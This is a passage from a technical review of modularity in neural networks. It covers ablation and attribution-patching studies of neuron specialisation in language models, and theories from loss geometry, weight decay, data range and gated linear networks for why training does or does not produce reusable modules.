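Saha and colleagues ran ablations only on the recurrent networks, although their abstract also describes content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, as separating under ablation. For the vision and language models, they tested whether similar inputs lie close together in each subspace, and they describe ablation as a natural next step.

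For the vision models, the researchers combined photographs with artistic styles, so that each image had a known content and a known style. They trained one subspace to bring together images with the same content and the other to bring together images with the same style. They took new images and found each one's 99 nearest neighbours in both subspaces. In Swin-Base, an image Transformer, neighbours with the same style were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace, while neighbours with the same content were 5 times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. When the researchers could only reorder neurons, both ratios were close to 1.

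The language results were similar. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the semantic subspace ranked a sentence with the same grammatical structure first only about 6% as often as the syntactic subspace did. The method didn't work in ResNets, an older family of image networks, where the ratios for content and style both stayed below 1.3.

Random labels and deliberately overlapping categories removed the effect in Swin-Base, so the subspaces probably reflect real structure in the model's activity. But the motion and colour networks had directions that carried information without affecting accuracy, and a style subspace might likewise contain information about style that the model never uses.

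The retrieval scores are also a poor way to compare rotations with general linear maps. A linear map can change which images are nearest neighbours by stretching useful directions within a subspace, without improving the separation between subspaces. In some settings, the vision maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Ablation avoids this problem because setting a whole block to zero has the same effect however much the map stretched the directions inside it.

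### Separate subspaces and shared ones

A double dissociation is evidence of specialisation, not reuse. The related tasks may have failed to separate because they share a subspace for a common step, but they would also fail to separate if their computations were mixed together.

Driscoll and colleagues give more direct evidence of reuse. They look for dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns in how a network's activity changes over time. One example is a ring attractor, a ring of nearly stable states that can store a direction as a position on the ring. To test whether two tasks share a motif, they gradually change the input that signals one task into the input that signals the other, and track the stable states. If these states move smoothly and keep the same kind of stability, they count the tasks as sharing a motif.

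By this test, tasks with similar steps often shared motifs. For example, a network used the same ring to remember a direction whether it later had to respond in that direction or the opposite one. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so limited size doesn't explain the sharing. The groups of related task stages were also more alike between trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, which suggests that the groups came from learning.

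This test is limited because the network never saw the blended inputs in training, and because a break along one path between two tasks doesn't prove that no smooth path exists. Driscoll and colleagues therefore also tested whether a network could reuse its motifs in a new task. They trained networks on two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and one that required memory. They then froze everything except the weights from a new task input, and trained those weights on a task that combined both requirements. The networks learned it about as fast as networks that had already practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never practised responding in the opposite direction learned it much more slowly.

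A network can use shared directions for some tasks and separate directions for others. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports that when 20 networks each learned five decision tasks, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth task, which required memory because it presented its options one after another, used a subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. Overlap alone is weaker evidence of reuse than Driscoll's learning experiment, because two different computations can use the same directions.

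Driscoll's networks even reused a memory for stimuli that arrived through different inputs. Two tasks required comparing stimuli, one through the first set of input neurons and the other through the second. Separate clusters processed the two inputs, and silencing one cluster left the other task largely intact, but both tasks stored the direction in the same ring attractor. The double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues instead learned the same operation twice. Those networks also had separate output neurons for each sum. Driscoll's networks used the same output neurons for every answer, which may have made a shared part easier to learn.

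## Specialised neurons in large language models

A language model could use separate directions of activity for different skills without having specialised neurons. In small models, Saha and colleagues found that grammar and meaning separate well as directions but poorly as sets of neurons. In much larger models, however, Han and colleagues found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on largely different neurons. Their results are good evidence of specialisation, but weaker evidence of reuse or self-contained modules.

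### Scoring a million neurons at once

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Han and colleagues studied the hidden neurons of the feed-forward steps in six models, each with between 1.3 and 2.5 million of these neurons. All six models are dense, meaning that every neuron processes every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parts for each token.

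The researchers built every task from minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem where a small difference changes the answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They kept only the pairs where a model got both versions right.

To test one neuron directly, an experimenter could replace its activation on one version with its activation on the other, and see how the model's answer changes. Doing this for every neuron would take over a million runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

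1. Run the model on both versions and record each neuron's activation, $z_i$, at the last token before the answer.
2. Compute $m$, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer to the other version.
3. Compute the gradient of $m$ for each neuron, which is how fast $m$ would change if that neuron's activation increased slightly.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the two activations:
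$$\text{attribution}_i=\big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$
5. Add up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs in the task, and select the neurons with the highest totals.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is the difference in activation times the gradient, or 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron that distinguishes the two words much more strongly but has a gradient of zero has no effect on the choice of verb, so its attribution is zero.

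Attribution patching assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, which is often wrong for large changes. Han and colleagues therefore used it to select neurons, then tested those neurons by ablation.

### Four domains of tasks

The study covers 46 tasks in four domains, each of which relies on a different network of regions in the human brain. The language tasks test grammar and word meaning. The formal reasoning tasks consist of arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical tasks include predicting whether an object floats or sinks, and the social tasks include inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. The models come from four families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

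For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between these sets by intersection over union (IoU), which averaged 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

Each ablation test took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another, replacing those neurons' activations with the values they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the figures for each domain.

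| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

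The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning because it has the strongest results and accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. The ablation result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. When the researchers randomly reassigned tasks to domains, a difference as large as the real one appeared about 7% of the time.

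They also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between the tasks' neurons. The groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random grouping. Because the researchers fixed the number of groups at four, the result doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

### How separate the neurons are

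For sets of equal size, an IoU of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain typically share only about 23% of their top neurons, so the domains are not unified internally. They are not completely separate from each other either, because the 3.0% IoU between domains is about 60 times the 0.05% expected from random sets of this size.

The separation is also clearest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Ablating these larger sets in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43 points within domains and about 17 points across them. Most of the specialisation is therefore in a small number of neurons, and the next most important ones are less specialised.

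The damage also depends on the replacement values. Activations from the other version of a problem remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. Using average activations instead in Qwen2.5-32B reduced the loss within a domain from 33 points to 8 for formal reasoning, and from 15 to under 2 for physical reasoning. The damage was still selective, since losses in other domains stayed below 1 point. But the model could usually answer without the information in these neurons.

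### What the GPT-2 comparison can show

To check whether the prompts alone could produce the pattern, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. The model got both versions right in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of pairs in the other domains. Guessing would score 25%, and the model did worse than that in the other domains because it usually picked the same answer for both versions.

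Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6.

This makes it unlikely that the prompts or the method produce the four domains automatically. It is weaker evidence that learning to reason separates the neurons. Attribution patching ranks neurons by how much they help a model distinguish two versions of a problem. If the difference doesn't affect GPT-2's output, its rankings for that task are probably mostly noise and would show little overlap however its neurons are organised.

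Besides being less able than the other models, GPT-2 is roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller and, unlike them, has had no extra training to follow instructions. Among the six large models, separation does not increase steadily with size. A model with 32 billion parameters has the highest overlap ratio, 5.9, while the largest model has a ratio of 4.3. Repeating the analysis at several points during one model's training would keep size constant and show whether neurons separate as the model learns to reason.

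Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent interference. A detective novel, for instance, may require a model to reason about motives and bullet trajectories at the same time, and training on one kind of reasoning could damage the other if both used the same neurons. The researchers did not test this explanation by varying the amount of interference.

### Shared words and shared templates

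Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so they might activate the same neurons without sharing any reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. Grouping tasks by these measures recovered the domains much less well, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.04 to 0.39.

They also found that belonging to the same domain predicts neuron overlap even after accounting for each of the four measures of similarity. However, the effect was 0.14 standard deviations after accounting for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three, so similar meaning may explain a good part of the overlap.

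These controls are better at ruling out shared vocabulary than shared format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved cases followed by a new one. In the published example, the solved cases show both possible answers, "absorbs" and "reflects", so the model only has to choose one and repeat it. Neurons that help with this could serve all seven tasks without representing any physics. Three of the four similarity measures ignore word order, so they can't capture a template's structure.

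Three social tasks also use two solved examples, which may be one reason physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains. A better control would put physical and social problems into the same template, and each physical problem into several templates.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Han and colleagues report that arithmetic tasks in different formats draw on the same neurons. The formats include digits, such as "132 − 129 =", and words, such as "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports similar sharing within grammar.

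This is some evidence of reuse. Digits and number words are different tokens, so a model could learn arithmetic separately for each, much as the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition separately for two pairs of inputs. But sharing is easier in a Transformer because the same feed-forward weights process every token, so both formats pass through the same neurons whether or not the model has a general adder.

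A high attribution also doesn't show whether a neuron helps with the addition or only carries one of the numbers being added. A more direct test would copy the activity of the shared neurons from a sum in digits into a different sum in words. If those neurons do the addition in both formats, the answer in words should change to match the sum in digits.

### Selective damage without self-contained modules

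In one demonstration, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the answer had faulty grammar but the physics was still right. When they did the same to the physical reasoning neurons, the physics was wrong but the grammar was fine. This is a double dissociation, although it comes from a single question.

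Disrupting neurons can also impair one kind of task and not another when the two share most of their computation. For example, a model might reason about objects and people with the same neurons, but use different neurons to turn the result into an answer. Disrupting the answer neurons for physical tasks would leave social tasks unaffected, even though the reasoning has no separate modules. Han's method could easily select such neurons, because it measures activity at the last token before the answer.

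Minimal pairs also hide some shared neurons. A neuron that is equally active for both versions of a problem gets an attribution of zero, however much the model needs it. The comparison may therefore miss neurons that help the model read any sentence. The analysis also leaves out attention, so the domains could share the parts that move information between words. Han and colleagues did not test whether the selected neurons could perform a task without the model's other neurons.

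### Circuits that are enough for a task

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) ran that kind of test and found much less separation. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five language tasks and five tasks that require knowledge or reasoning, such as tracking which object is in which box.

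For each task, the researchers searched for a circuit of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They ranked the connections using a more accurate form of attribution patching that computes gradients at several points between two versions of a problem. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried signals from the other version. The average circuit contained 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

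They compared circuits by their overlap and by how well the circuit for one task could perform another. To measure the second, they used

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

where $m$ is the full model's performance on the task, $m_C$ is its performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_\varnothing$ is its performance when every signal comes from the other version. $F$ is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it recovers nothing. The table gives the medians.

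| Pair of tasks | Overlap (IoU) | Performance recovered ($F$) |
|---|---|---|
| Two language tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two other tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits for language tasks overlap with each other barely more than with the circuits for other tasks. Testing each circuit's performance on other tasks shows some separation between the groups, but a circuit usually recovers little of the performance on another task, even one in its own group.

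Every circuit also included every feed-forward block. Hanna and colleagues call these shared blocks an "MLP backbone" (a feed-forward block is also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). Excluding the connections common to all circuits at least halved the circuits' size, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

This is compatible with Han's results. A circuit has to include nearly everything that a task needs, whereas Han's main analysis covers only the neurons with the largest effects, and the separation shrinks as the comparison includes more neurons. Hanna's five language tasks are also more varied than Han's eight, three of which test the same kind of agreement, between words such as "this" or "these" and a noun.

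Hanna's results are also evidence against a single module for numbers. In Llama-3 8B, the circuit for simple arithmetic overlapped little with the circuit for choosing a year later than a given one. By contrast, the circuits for three tasks that required tracking people or objects had an average IoU of 0.27 across the five models, which suggests that these tasks share some steps.

### Modules chosen by an algorithm

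Han and Hanna both started with tasks chosen in advance, as earlier work on modules in language models usually did. In 2022, researchers described "skill neurons", whose disruption impairs a particular task. *Emergent modularity in pre-trained transformers* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found specific neurons responsible for distinct functions. Because the sets of neurons found for different functions could overlap considerably, *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for modules without naming the functions first.

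They ran a varied collection of texts through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded $A_{ij}$, the average strength of neuron $i$'s activity on text $j$. They then divided the neurons and the texts into $K$ matching groups, so that neurons in group $U_k$ are especially active on texts in group $S_k$. The best division maximises

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|}\times\frac{K}{\sum_k\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

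The first factor is the average activity within matching groups. The second factor keeps the groups from becoming very unequal. It is 2,500 when two modules have 50 neurons and 50 texts each, but only about 2 when one module has 99 of each and the other has 1 of each.

The algorithm starts with groups from a standard clustering method. It moves each neuron in turn to the group that gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes group.

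With 10 groups, the modules appeared to correspond to recognisable subjects such as programming and writing. With 20, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the largest model with 15 groups, a simple classifier predicted a text's category with 82% accuracy from each module's average activity. But it reached 79% with groups from ordinary k-means clustering, so most of this information doesn't depend on these particular modules.

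The method puts every neuron in exactly one group, so it can't show that the modules are really separate. Yu and colleagues also set the number of groups in advance, at 5, 10, 15 or 20, and no number stood out as the natural choice. Their evidence concerns neuron activity, so it doesn't show that a skill depends on its module. It does suggest that activity can reveal groups where weights do not, since the weight-based groups in the small language model Pythia-70m were heavily interconnected.

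### Overlap between social reasoning, mathematics and other skills

Two studies of social reasoning found little separation using a localiser, a method from brain imaging. The experimenter gives the model two kinds of text, such as stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs, and selects the units whose activity differs most between them.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried this on 11 language models. They set the top 1% of units to zero and measured the effect on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe or want. Removing the "mathematics" units lowered scores more on all three tests than removing the "theory of mind" units, and removing the "theory of mind" units did not lower scores significantly more than removing random ones.

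This is stronger evidence against the localiser than against specialisation. The localiser selects units by how much their activity differs, without testing whether the difference affects the answer. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and that setting such neurons to zero can damage a model generally. Jamaa and colleagues also used only ten stories of each kind.

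*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,400 texts in all to select units, and obtained a clearer result on separate tests. In 20 models, removing theory of mind units also impaired pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker implies, as with irony). It had a similar effect on keeping track of objects, which suggests some of the shared units support a more general skill.

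However, removing other units did much of the same damage. Removing these units lowered performance on theory of mind by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, only 0.06 more than removing an equal number of units that did not respond to the contrast. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and the effect of the ablation.

Both skills would probably count as social reasoning in Han's scheme, so their shared units do not contradict his four domains. The units shared with object tracking are harder to fit into those domains.

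The language of a problem may also matter more than its subject. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a general language model with a version specialised for mathematics. They selected the 1% of channels, each the output of one row of weights, whose activity differed most between the two models. Mathematics and science shared 68% of these channels in English and 81% in Arabic, but mathematics in English shared only 25% with mathematics in Arabic.

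Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe the channels for different abilities as largely disentangled. They selected channels where two related models respond differently, which does not establish that a model needs those channels for its answer, so the selection is only indirect evidence about modules. But the pattern resembles what Csordás and colleagues found in much smaller networks, where sharing depended more on where the data came from than on the operation.

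## Why ordinary training does not favour modular solutions

It is not obvious why training would produce a network that learns addition twice instead of reusing one copy. Researchers have offered four main explanations, which can all be true at once. Routing data to a shared part may be hard to learn, modular and mixed solutions may have the same loss, a second copy may have no disadvantage when the network has spare capacity, and the data may not be enough to identify the separate factors. Routing and spare capacity mainly explain a lack of reuse, while the other two mainly explain a lack of specialisation. One theory instead predicts that training favours shared parts, because they learn faster.

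### Moving data with the same weights that change it

Csordás and colleagues suspect that the obstacle to reuse is routing. One adder can serve both a+b and c+d only if both pairs reach it in the same form and the results go to different outputs. An ordinary network can move data only through its weights, which also change the data. Moving a pair of numbers without changing their representation takes a special pattern of weights, which the researchers find is hard for networks to learn. It may be easier to learn a second adder where the data already are.

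In double addition, the network represents the two pairs differently from the start of training. Each pair has its own first-layer weights, initialised with different random values, so 17 and 25 produce one pattern of activity as a and b and another as c and d. Gradient descent can improve the processing of each pattern separately, and the loss does not reward making the patterns alike.

The best evidence for this explanation is the network in which the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's. Its hidden layers then used almost the same weights for both sums, so the obstacle seems to lie in the connections to and from those layers. But this network avoids half of the routing problem, because its two sets of outputs have identical weights. Both sets should give the same answer, so the experimenter has to know which one to read.

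Csordás and colleagues argue that attention helps a Transformer reuse a module only in some cases. Attention can move data between tokens, and each layer applies the same weights to every token. A Transformer could therefore use one multiplier for both products in a×b + c×d, computing them in parallel in the same layer. In a×b×c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

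Running the same layer repeatedly would remove that restriction. But attention would still only choose which vectors enter the layer. It couldn't direct data between the modules inside the layer or rearrange the numbers within a vector. Storing each concept in a separate vector would help, but the right size for a concept can change during a task. For example, to sort pairs of numbers by their first number, a network has to read that number alone and then move the whole pair.

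Routing alone also does not explain some results well. On permuted MNIST, where all tasks use the same outputs, the network could use old weights for new tasks but rarely did so until it ran out of free weights. Driscoll's recurrent networks learned to store directions from two separate sets of inputs in the same ring attractor.

No experiment has yet measured the difficulty of routing directly. A researcher could train a network on a+b, freeze its hidden layers, and time how long new input and output weights take to learn c+d through them. If routing is the obstacle to reuse, learning c+d from scratch should be faster.

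### A loss that does not distinguish modular from mixed

The loss may also give training no reason to choose a modular solution. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* describes functional modules as having no explicit pressure to form, apart from the learning algorithm's interaction with the statistics of the data. A linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs shows what this means. Its task is to return both inputs unchanged, and two possible weight matrices for the first layer are

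$$I=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the weight matrix in both layers is the identity $I$, each hidden neuron carries one input, so the network is modular. If the first layer is instead a 45-degree rotation $R$, each hidden neuron carries a mixture of the inputs, and a second layer of $R^\top$ undoes the rotation. Both networks give the right answer for every input, so their losses are equal.

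L2 regularisation doesn't favour $I$ or $R$ either. The squared weights of $I$ add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and those of $R$ to 4 × ½ = 2. As *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* points out, rotating the neurons never changes this penalty. L1 regularisation favours $I$, because the absolute values add up to 2 for $I$ and 4 × 0.707 = 2.83 for $R$. However, in the same paper's test of a linear network with 32 hidden neurons, L1 alone produced wiring that was sparse but not modular.

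The example also helps explain the paper's claim that modular solutions are a vanishing share of all solutions. Any rotation works as the first layer if the second reverses it, but only rotations by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees keep the two inputs in separate neurons. If we allow an error of one degree, about 2% of rotations are modular. With ten inputs, a rotation has 45 independent angles, all of which have to be nearly right, so the modular share is far smaller.

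Non-linear neurons break the exact tie between the modular and rotated networks. With ReLU hidden neurons and inputs of 1 and 3, the modular network still returns 1 and 3. In the rotated network, the first hidden neuron's total is −1.41, which ReLU turns into zero, so the outputs are 2 and 2. But if the inputs always lie between 0 and 4, a bias of 2.83 keeps that total from going negative, and the next layer can cancel the bias's effect. An ordinary loss doesn't penalise the extra activity, so mixed solutions remain available.

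A solution can be rare and still be easy to reach. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023) simulates the evolution of small networks of on-off switches in which random errors flip about 1% of the states at each step. Modular, error-correcting designs are a tiny fraction of the possible networks, yet evolution tended to produce them on tasks that combined several simple operations. On a simpler task, evolution usually found error-correcting designs after trying only about 10⁸ of some 10⁴⁰ possible networks. Rarity therefore matters most when nothing guides the search, and in these simulations the noise guided it.

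Counting solutions can also mislead because gradient descent doesn't pick them at random. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that the solutions most relevant to learning algorithms lie in dense clusters, while typical solutions are isolated. If modular solutions lie in larger regions of good weights, training could favour them even if they are rare.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that modular solutions do lie in larger regions. They use the learning coefficient

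$$\lambda=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\;\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon)$$

where $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. In the simplest case, every weight either affects the loss quadratically or is free, meaning that changing it has no effect. Then $\lambda$ is half the number of weights that are not free. If $\epsilon$ falls by a factor of 100, each of those weights shrinks the volume by a factor of 10, so solutions with more free weights keep more of their volume.

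Changing one weight can limit how freely another can change. For example, if the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$ and both weights are zero, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but not both together. Bushnaq and colleagues reason that changes inside separate modules can't conflict like this, so the network's free directions include those of every module. Connections between modules add constraints. Other things being equal, a modular network should therefore have a lower $\lambda$ and lie in a larger region.

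This argument is heuristic, and it fails if modularity adds necessary weights in some other way or if a task has no good modular solution. It also doesn't distinguish between solutions in the linear example, where a rotation maps the region around one solution exactly onto the region around another. The theory behind $\lambda$ describes Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to all possible settings of the weights. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is still an open problem whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way.

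### When a second copy costs nothing

If a network has far more weights than its task needs, a second adder can use weights that would otherwise go unused. An ordinary loss doesn't penalise duplicates, so training doesn't favour removing one.

The permuted MNIST result supports this. Network size also affected sharing in the addition and multiplication experiment. A network with hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 neurons could already learn both operations, but the proportion of shared weights kept changing as Csordás and colleagues tried larger networks, with up to 4,000 neurons per layer. The amount of sharing in a large network therefore depends partly on the size the experimenter chose.

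Weight decay, which is L2 regularisation in most ordinary training, can make copies costly. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, show how this works for ReLU neurons. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves its effect on the network unchanged. The cheapest balance gives both sets of weights equal length, so for one hidden layer the total penalty is proportional to

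$$\sum_k \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert$$

where $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the input and output weights of neuron $k$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares.

If two outputs need the same feature of the same inputs, two separate neurons, each with input and output weights of length 1, have a total weight penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single neuron connected to both outputs has output weights of length √2, so its penalty is only 1.41. The table extends this calculation to other arrangements. Where the inputs are separate, the calculation is for a network that processes one set at a time.

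| Inputs | Outputs | Cost of two copies | Cost of one shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Separate | 2 | 1.41 |
| Separate | Same | 2 | 1.41 |
| Separate | Separate | 2 | 2 |

Sharing a subnetwork saves nothing when the inputs and outputs are both separate, as in double addition. This is consistent with the finding that sharing depends on where the inputs and outputs are, and with Driscoll's networks, which reused a memory for separate inputs that led to the same outputs.

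The tie in the last row disappears in deeper networks, because sharing also removes the duplicate weights between hidden layers. With one neuron in each of two hidden layers, half the sum of squared weights is 3 for two copies and about 2.38 for a shared pathway. Weight decay should therefore favour a single adder in a deep network, if training can find it. Csordás and colleagues don't list weight decay among their settings for double addition, so repeating the experiment with it would be a simple test.

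Weight decay can also encourage sharing that isn't useful. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) studies networks with one hidden layer, where each output fits a different set of labels for the same inputs. In these networks, weight decay encourages solutions in which a few neurons contribute to every task, and the results don't require the tasks to be similar. Such a network might save weights by using the same neurons for unrelated functions instead of letting them specialise.

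### Factors that the data do not separate

A network can learn that two factors are separate only if they vary separately in the data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that this can happen even when the factors are statistically dependent, so that knowing one gives some information about the other. It depends mostly on whether the extreme values of the factors occur together.

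The researchers first studied linear networks that store several factors and reproduce them exactly, with no negative activations. Among these networks, they looked for the one with the lowest energy, which combines the squared activations and the squared weights. They counted a network as modular if each neuron depends on at most one factor.

Consider two uncorrelated factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which both range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A mixed neuron and the two separate neurons that could replace it have the activations

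$$z=s_1+s_2+b,\qquad z'=s_1+b',\qquad z''=s_2+b''$$

Each bias has to be just large enough to prevent negative values, so $b'$ and $b''$ are both 1. The rest of the energy is equal for the two designs, so the mixed neuron uses less energy only if $b^2$ is below $1^2+1^2=2$.

If both factors are sometimes −1 at once, the bias $b$ has to be 2. Its square is 4, so separate neurons have a lower penalty. If the sum of the factors never falls below −1, a bias of 1 is enough, and the mixed neuron has a lower penalty.

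The general condition covers any number of factors and allows them to be correlated. With each factor shifted to average zero, and flipped if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest, the best network is modular if and only if every possible set of weights $w$ satisfies

$$\Big(\min_i\sum_j w_j s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\langle s_js_k\rangle>\sum_j\Big(w_j\min_i s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

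where $i$ labels the examples and the angle brackets mean an average over them. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, the second corrects for correlations, and the right side is the total squared bias of separate neurons. In one test, removing a single example changed the best solution from modular to mixed.

Dorrell and colleagues found similar patterns in non-linear networks. In one task, a network had to report which of nine regions of an image contained a single bright pixel, and where in that region the pixel was. When the network had ReLU neurons and penalties on activity and weights, it represented region and position in separate neurons. When the researchers removed extreme combinations of region and position (the corners) from the data, individual neurons came to represent a mix of both. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not cause mixing, and correlating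 region and position while keeping every combination possible caused less mixing than removing the corners.

Without these constraints, the network did not form modules even when region and position were independent. Good data are therefore not enough to produce modules in ordinary training, which supports the explanation that the loss does not favour modular solutions over non-modular ones. The theory also assumes that the network reproduces every example perfectly, so a single rare example can determine whether modules form. A network that is allowed small errors in exchange for lower energy ignores very rare combinations.

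A network may also need a great many examples to discover that factors are separate. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* considers tasks with $D$ inputs, where each output depends on just one of them. A network that can learn any function has to discover from the data that the other inputs don't matter, which the paper models as follows:

1. To tell whether an output depends on an input, the network has to compare examples that are close together, within a small cube of side $\Delta x$.
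2. Estimating the effects of all $D$ inputs takes roughly $\beta D$ examples inside that cube, where $\beta$ is larger when the estimates are noisy or have to be precise.
3. If $N$ examples are spread evenly over a larger cube of side $L$, about $N(\Delta x/L)^D$ of them fall inside the small one.
4. The number of examples needed is therefore
$$N^*\approx\beta D\Big(\frac{L}{\Delta x}\Big)^D$$

If $L$ is four times $\Delta x$ and $\beta$ is 1, a task with two factors needs 32 examples, one with four needs 1,024, and one with eight needs more than 500,000. In the paper's experiments, the number of examples needed for modular wiring also grew exponentially, even with a penalty designed to produce modules. A network given the structure of the task in advance could learn each function separately, and the number of examples it needed would not grow with the number of factors.

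This calculation assumes a learner with no initial preference for simple or separable functions, and a network with such a preference might need fewer examples. The data explanation also can't account for double addition, where all four numbers varied over the same range and the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy. The training data contained good evidence that the sums were separate, but a network can compute them separately without using the same adder for both.

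### The neural race: shared pathways learn faster

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, give a reason to expect reuse. They study gated deep linear networks, in which switches called gates turn groups of neurons and connections on or off for each example. The activity of group $v$ is

$$h_v=g_v\sum_q g_q W_q h_{s(q)}$$

where the sum covers the connections $q$ into the group, $W_q$ holds their weights, $h_{s(q)}$ is the activity of the group they come from, and $g_v$ and $g_q$ are the gates. With fixed gates, the network is linear, which makes its learning mathematically tractable. Because the gates can differ between examples, the network as a whole can compute non-linear functions.

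Their main task resembles a larger version of double addition. There are $M$ sets of inputs and $M$ sets of outputs, and the network has to apply the same mapping from any input set to any output set. Each of the $M^2$ routes could have its own hidden pathway, or several routes could share one. If $P$ routes go through each hidden pathway and training covers all of them, the weights change as

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_2B_1\big[S-B_2B_1^2D\big]$$

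$$\tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\big[S-B_2B_1^2D\big]$$

Here $B_1$ is the strength of the input and output weights, $B_2$ is the strength of the hidden weights, and $\tau$ sets the overall speed. $S$ measures how strongly the inputs predict the answers, and $D$ now measures how much the inputs vary. The expression in brackets is the remaining error.

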